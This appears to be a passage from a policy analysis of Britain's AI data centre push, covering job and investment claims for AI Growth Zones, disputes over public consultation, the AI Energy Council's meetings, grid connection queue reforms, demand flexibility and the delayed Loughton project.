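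Dell announced at the same time that it would move its Scottish team to an office in Lanarkshire's AI Innovation Park. The government said this would create skilled jobs but did not say how many. Staff who move from another Dell office will help the local economy but will not add to employment in Scotland.

### £28.2 billion and 15,000 jobs

In the progress report, DSIT credited the five zones with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and "creating more than 15,000 jobs", which suggests that the investment and jobs had already arrived. But the government named one of the five, Lanarkshire, only that day, and told the UK Parliament that the jobs there would come "over the coming years".

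DSIT gave no breakdown of the £28.2 billion, but the £20 billion for the North East and £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire add up to exactly that amount. This could be a coincidence, since counting only those two figures would leave nothing for the other three zones. If it isn't, about 70% of the "investment" is the North East figure, which was DSIT's estimate of what it would cost to use an electricity supply.

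Lanarkshire's £300 million is about 1% of the £28.2 billion. Developers have probably signed other contracts, especially in the North East, so the share under contract is likely higher. But DSIT did not say how much of the total was under contract or how much anyone had spent.

The job figures have a similar problem. DSIT explained where they came from in replies to several campaign groups, which EuropeanPowell summarises:

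| Zone | Jobs promised | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| North East | 5,000 | The data centres' developer |
| South Wales | 5,000 | The North East figure, reused |
| North Wales | 3,450 | Oxford Economics, for the government |
| Lanarkshire | 3,400 | The North East figure, scaled down |

These add up to 16,850, and about 80% of them are based on one developer's estimate. Foxglove (2026), a campaign group that investigated the claims with the Financial Times, objected that such sources have a clear financial interest in new data centres. The estimate may still be right for Northumberland, but DSIT had no good reason to assume that it would also fit Bridgend.

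Most of the jobs would also be temporary or outside the data centres. A DSIT minister said the North East zone would create 1,600 jobs directly, 1,200 of them in construction. That leaves 400 permanent posts across ten data centres, or 8% of the 5,000. The other 3,400 would presumably be at suppliers and local businesses, where it is much harder to tell which jobs exist because of the zone.

### The dispute over consultation

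In a report published on 27 October 2026, Spotlight on Corruption called for a pause on new zones and AI data centres until the government sets strict criteria for them. It complained mainly that ministers had held no national public consultation on either, while Germany, Canada and Ireland had consulted widely on their data centre strategies.

The group also examined who met ministers and the most senior officials between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres. Ministers met no environmental groups and two community groups, both after deciding to designate the groups' areas. In the three months before DSIT published the support package, all 30 organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses, according to EuropeanPowell.

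Developers did most of the local consulting themselves. QTS sent out 115,000 leaflets in the North East. Vantage asked people in Bridgend the leading question "why do you think data centres are important to Wales?"

A government spokesperson replied that data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them" and that the government welcomed environmental groups' views, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). DSIT has also said that it did consult environmental organisations, but Smoke found no evidence of this in *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (2026). Spotlight's count leaves out meetings with officials below director general, so it could have missed some contact. DSIT could settle the question by naming the organisations and the dates.

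The government has a better defence in the planning system. Residents can comment on individual planning applications, and in November 2025 DSIT promised to consult on a national policy statement for data centres, which the government has since published in draft. But the draft covers how to judge applications for very large data centres, and by the time the public could comment on it, ministers had already decided to create the zones and where to put most of them. *UK Government Rejects National Consultation on Environmental Impact of AI Data Centres* (Orwell, 2026) reported that the government rejected calls for such a consultation in late November 2026.

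Ministers chose to set conditions for developers instead. Alongside the November Budget they published a Data Centre Covenant with five tests that "strategic" data centres must meet to get government help with power and planning. Developers must show that they are helping to lower electricity bills, investing in local communities, meeting environmental standards, creating jobs and strengthening national security. In an interview for Alexander (2026), Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth". The tests cover the subjects that Spotlight said ministers had neglected, but their value will depend on whether ministers refuse to help projects that fail them.

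## Could the AI Energy Council find enough electricity?

The AI Energy Council could advise ministers on electricity, but it had no power over the connections queue, the list of projects waiting to join the grid, and no money for cables or power stations. In April 2026 the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans and balances Britain's electricity system, told the council that 6GW of AI data centres was manageable. The government expects the country to need that much by 2030. Getting power to each site by the date it is needed is harder, and some data centres around London may have to wait until the 2030s.

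### Members and meetings

In its January 2025 reply to Clifford's plan, the government promised to set up the council. The council's members included companies that want electricity, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the data centre operator Equinix. Members from the energy sector included EDF, Scottish Power, National Grid, NESO and the regulator, Ofgem. Clifford attended the first two meetings.

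Under its terms of reference, *AI Energy Council* (2025), the council was to advise on whether the energy system was ready for AI, promote low-carbon power and encourage the safe use of AI in the energy industry. Members were unpaid and could discuss only information cleared for public release. That rule made their discussions easy to publish but less useful for forecasting, because companies' plans for particular sites are often confidential.

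The technology and energy secretaries were to chair a meeting of the council every quarter. They chaired the first two, on 8 April and 30 June 2025. In *Technology and Energy Secretaries chair second AI Energy Council meeting* (2025), the government promised another in the autumn, but the council did not meet until 1 December, and then next on 13 April 2026. Junior ministers stood in for both secretaries at these two meetings.

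There is no public record of a meeting since then. Had the council met quarterly, it would have held about seven meetings by the end of November 2026. By then its 12-month term had run out, and Burnham had broken up DSIT, which provided one of the chairs. In June, Ofgem still planned to report to the council that autumn, so the council may have met without publishing minutes yet.

### How much electricity?

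The first meeting mostly settled the council's agenda. The *AI Energy Council minutes* (2025) for 8 April record a prediction by the research group Epoch AI that AI could need tens of gigawatts by 2030, but give no separate figure for Britain.

In June, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) told the council that British data centres' electricity demand could triple by 2030, to around 7% of the national total. It also showed members a map of the grid, with more room for new connections in the north of Scotland and heavy congestion in south-east England. The International Energy Agency expected most of AI's electricity use to come from inference. This makes the room in Scotland less useful, because members thought inference usually had to happen near users to give quick answers. According to the *AI Energy Council minutes* (2025) for that meeting, members expected data centres opening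 before 2030 to rely heavily on reallocated grid connections.

In April, NESO said that demand of 6GW broadly matched its planning for Clean Power 2030, the government's programme for a largely carbon-free electricity supply, but that going further "would require further work". The *AI Energy Council minutes* (2025) for 1 December list an action for everyone to consider scenarios of 6GW, 8GW and 10GW.

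Peak electricity demand in Great Britain is about 45GW, so 6GW of data centres would equal about 13% of it and 10GW would equal 22%. About 2GW of data centres already existed, and adding 4GW would raise the peak by about 9% if they all ran at full power when demand was highest.

NESO's 7% is a share of annual electricity use. Britain uses roughly 300 terawatt-hours a year, so 7% is an average of about 2.4GW. Either NESO expected data centres to run far below their maximum, or it expected fewer of them than the government did. A low average doesn't help network companies much, because their cables have to carry the maximum.

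### The argument over gas

At the June meeting, members also discussed data centres generating their own electricity with natural gas fuel cells so that they could start before the grid was ready. *UK's AI ambitions clash with its climate goals* (Bambridge, 2025) reported this as a warning to ministers that technology companies must be allowed to burn more fossil fuels.

The minutes use milder language, describing the fuel cells as an "interim measure" without naming the person who suggested them. But fuel cells running on natural gas conflicted with climate policy because they emit carbon dioxide, and the council was supposed to be promoting low-carbon power. The interim could also be long, since projects were waiting up to eight years for a connection, according to techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*.

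Kyle said the government would power AI through "responsible, sustainable energy sources". In a parliamentary answer that September, published in Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2025), the energy minister Michael Shanks said the council was looking for faster connections compatible with Clean Power 2030. Neither minister ruled out gas, and developers kept pursuing it. Ofgem counted about 117 active enquiries and applications for gas connections in its *Connect Update* (2026), and believed they came mainly from data centres that wanted to open before they had grid power.

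### Why the queue is so long

To join the connections queue, a developer asks for a certain amount of power at a certain site. If the developer accepts the offer, it holds that capacity until the connection is ready. The network companies must plan for the project even if nobody ever builds it.

Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation published in July, explains why the queue for grid connections attracts speculators. A place in the queue has traditionally cost little more than the technical studies and paperwork. Land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them, so some firms secure both and try to sell the site to a company that will build. A firm can hold queue places for several sites and make a good return by selling just one. Serious developers also apply for connections at several sites in case one falls through. At least 9GW of data centre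 projects had joined the queue as battery projects and later changed their stated use.

Between November 2024 and June 2025 the queue for all large electricity users grew from 41GW to 125GW, almost three times peak demand. About 73GW of the queue was for around 315 data centre projects. Most of the rest was for hydrogen production, industry and transport. Ofgem estimated that building all the data centres would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of Britain's annual GDP.

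Meeting the government's 2030 forecast would require only about one-eighteenth of the 73GW proposed, so the difficulty is working out which proposals are real. Forty projects of 500MW or more account for 43% of the capacity, so checking the largest ones carefully would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Cleaning up the queue

NESO and Ofgem were already reforming the queue for grid connections when the council first met. The government's launch announcement, *AI Energy Council to ensure UK's energy infrastructure ready for AI revolution*, said the changes could release more than 400GW and speed up large data centres. But the 2025 reform did most for companies that generate or store electricity. They had to show that their projects were "ready" and "needed", while data centres and other users only had to be ready. New Energy World reports that network operators brought forward 7.8GW of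 generation projects by an average of six years.

In July 2026 Ofgem proposed that developers of data centres above 40MW put up a deposit of about £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, or £119 million to £356 million for a 500MW project. They would get the deposit back when the site was connected and lose it if they abandoned the project. At set stages they would also have to show that they had a credible customer, enough money and orders for the electrical equipment that takes longest to arrive. Projects that failed these checks could lose their place in the connection queue.

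Of the 120 organisations and individuals that answered an earlier call for views, 76 supported some kind of fee and 14 opposed it. Only 18 backed the version Ofgem chose, with the full deposit due at the start. More preferred a deposit returned in stages or one that grew over time. Ofgem judged that a single large deposit would deter speculators best and be the simplest to run. This is reasonable, although such a deposit also favours companies with plenty of cash. The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem planned to decide by the end of the year.

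Deposits would shorten the queue but would not add any cables. Ofgem's *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) called the time needed to build networks and power stations "a key source of delay" for well-advanced projects. Ofgem was preparing to let more developers build high-voltage equipment themselves and hand it over to the network company. Some Irish projects built this way cost about 20% less and finished 11 months sooner. Council members had warned in December that shortages of skilled workers and equipment would limit what developers could build.

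In March, the government consulted on giving strategically important projects priority, in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*. It was also setting up a Connections Accelerator Service to help important projects facing delays.

It is hard to credit the council with much of this. The government committed in November 2025 to tackling speculative applications, before council members discussed them on 1 December. The council's working group on grid connections may have influenced that decision, though the published minutes do not show it. The power to change the queue lay with Ofgem, NESO and the government, which were already talking to one another.

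### Using less at the right moment

The council had a clearer effect on flexibility, which means getting data centres to use less power when the grid is short of it. The grid has to cope with the busiest hours of the year, so a data centre that can cut back during those hours is much easier to connect. At the April meeting, officials presented three options, according to the *AI Energy Council minutes* (2026):

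- Curtailment: the system operator could order data centres to cut their use in an emergency.
- Non-firm connections: a data centre would accept limits on its supply under conditions agreed in advance, perhaps in return for connecting sooner.
- Voluntary services: data centres would be paid to reduce their use when asked.

The companies preferred voluntary cuts in electricity use to compulsory ones. Cloud providers promise their customers round-the-clock service, and some of their computers run essential national services that are hard to separate from the rest. Members feared that non-firm connections would put off investors and make data centres rely on diesel generators, and several warned that badly designed incentives could send investment abroad. Their preference is unsurprising, since they would bear the cost of compulsory cuts. But the promise of round-the-clock service is a weaker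 objection for AI training, which can often pause and resume, than for a hospital's records system.

Members also pointed out that a data centre need not switch off completely, because it can slow down some of its chips or draw on batteries. National Grid, the electricity research institute EPRI and several technology companies tested this in London, using software from the American company Emerald AI. EPRI's *DCFlex* reports that the data centre cut its power use by up to 30–40% within seconds without disrupting critical work. The test covered just 96 Nvidia chips, according to Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management*, so it shows that the method works but not how many paying customers would accept it.

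The Royal Academy of Engineering told the council that Britain had wasted 8.3 terawatt-hours of potential wind power in 2024. Spread evenly over the year, that would run about 950MW of data centres. But the surplus comes in bursts on windy days, so even a data centre near the wind farms would have to move work to those times to use much of it.

The council recommended a working group on flexibility, and Ofgem responded by planning a Flex Technical Taskforce to study how much data centres could cut their electricity use and how much the grid needed them to. Ofgem favoured voluntary measures but was considering compulsory curtailment as a last resort. It argued that this could let more data centres connect, since NESO could plan less cautiously if it knew it could reduce their demand in an emergency. The taskforce was due to report to the council in autumn 2026.

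### Loughton

Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton in Essex, outside the AI Growth Zones, shows that a national electricity total can be a poor guide to a single site. Nscale and Microsoft announced the project during Donald Trump's visit in September 2025. It was to hold 23,040 Nvidia chips, start at 50MW with room to grow to 90MW, and open in early 2027. At 90MW it would use as much electricity in a year as about 315,000 homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). A 90MW load is only 0.2% of national peak demand.

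Grid officials told Nscale that they did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew. It had been the only publicly announced customer, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026). *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the withdrawal to the wait for power. This is the most likely explanation, but Microsoft said only that the decision "relates to a single site". Nscale called the delay a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was still committed to Loughton and looking for other sources of power.

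Microsoft attended the June 2025 council meeting where NESO showed how congested the south-east was, and agreed to use Loughton less than three months later. A regional map can't show whether one site will get a connection, and Nscale may have had good reason to expect one. Still, the council had no way to turn NESO's warning into a decision about where to build.

Ofgem's proposed rules could make Nscale's position harder. A 90MW project would need a deposit of £21 million to £64 million and evidence of a credible customer. Nscale has other computing customers, and one of them might satisfy the customer requirement. Otherwise it would have to find a new tenant to keep its place in the queue, even though grid power is not expected until the 2030s.
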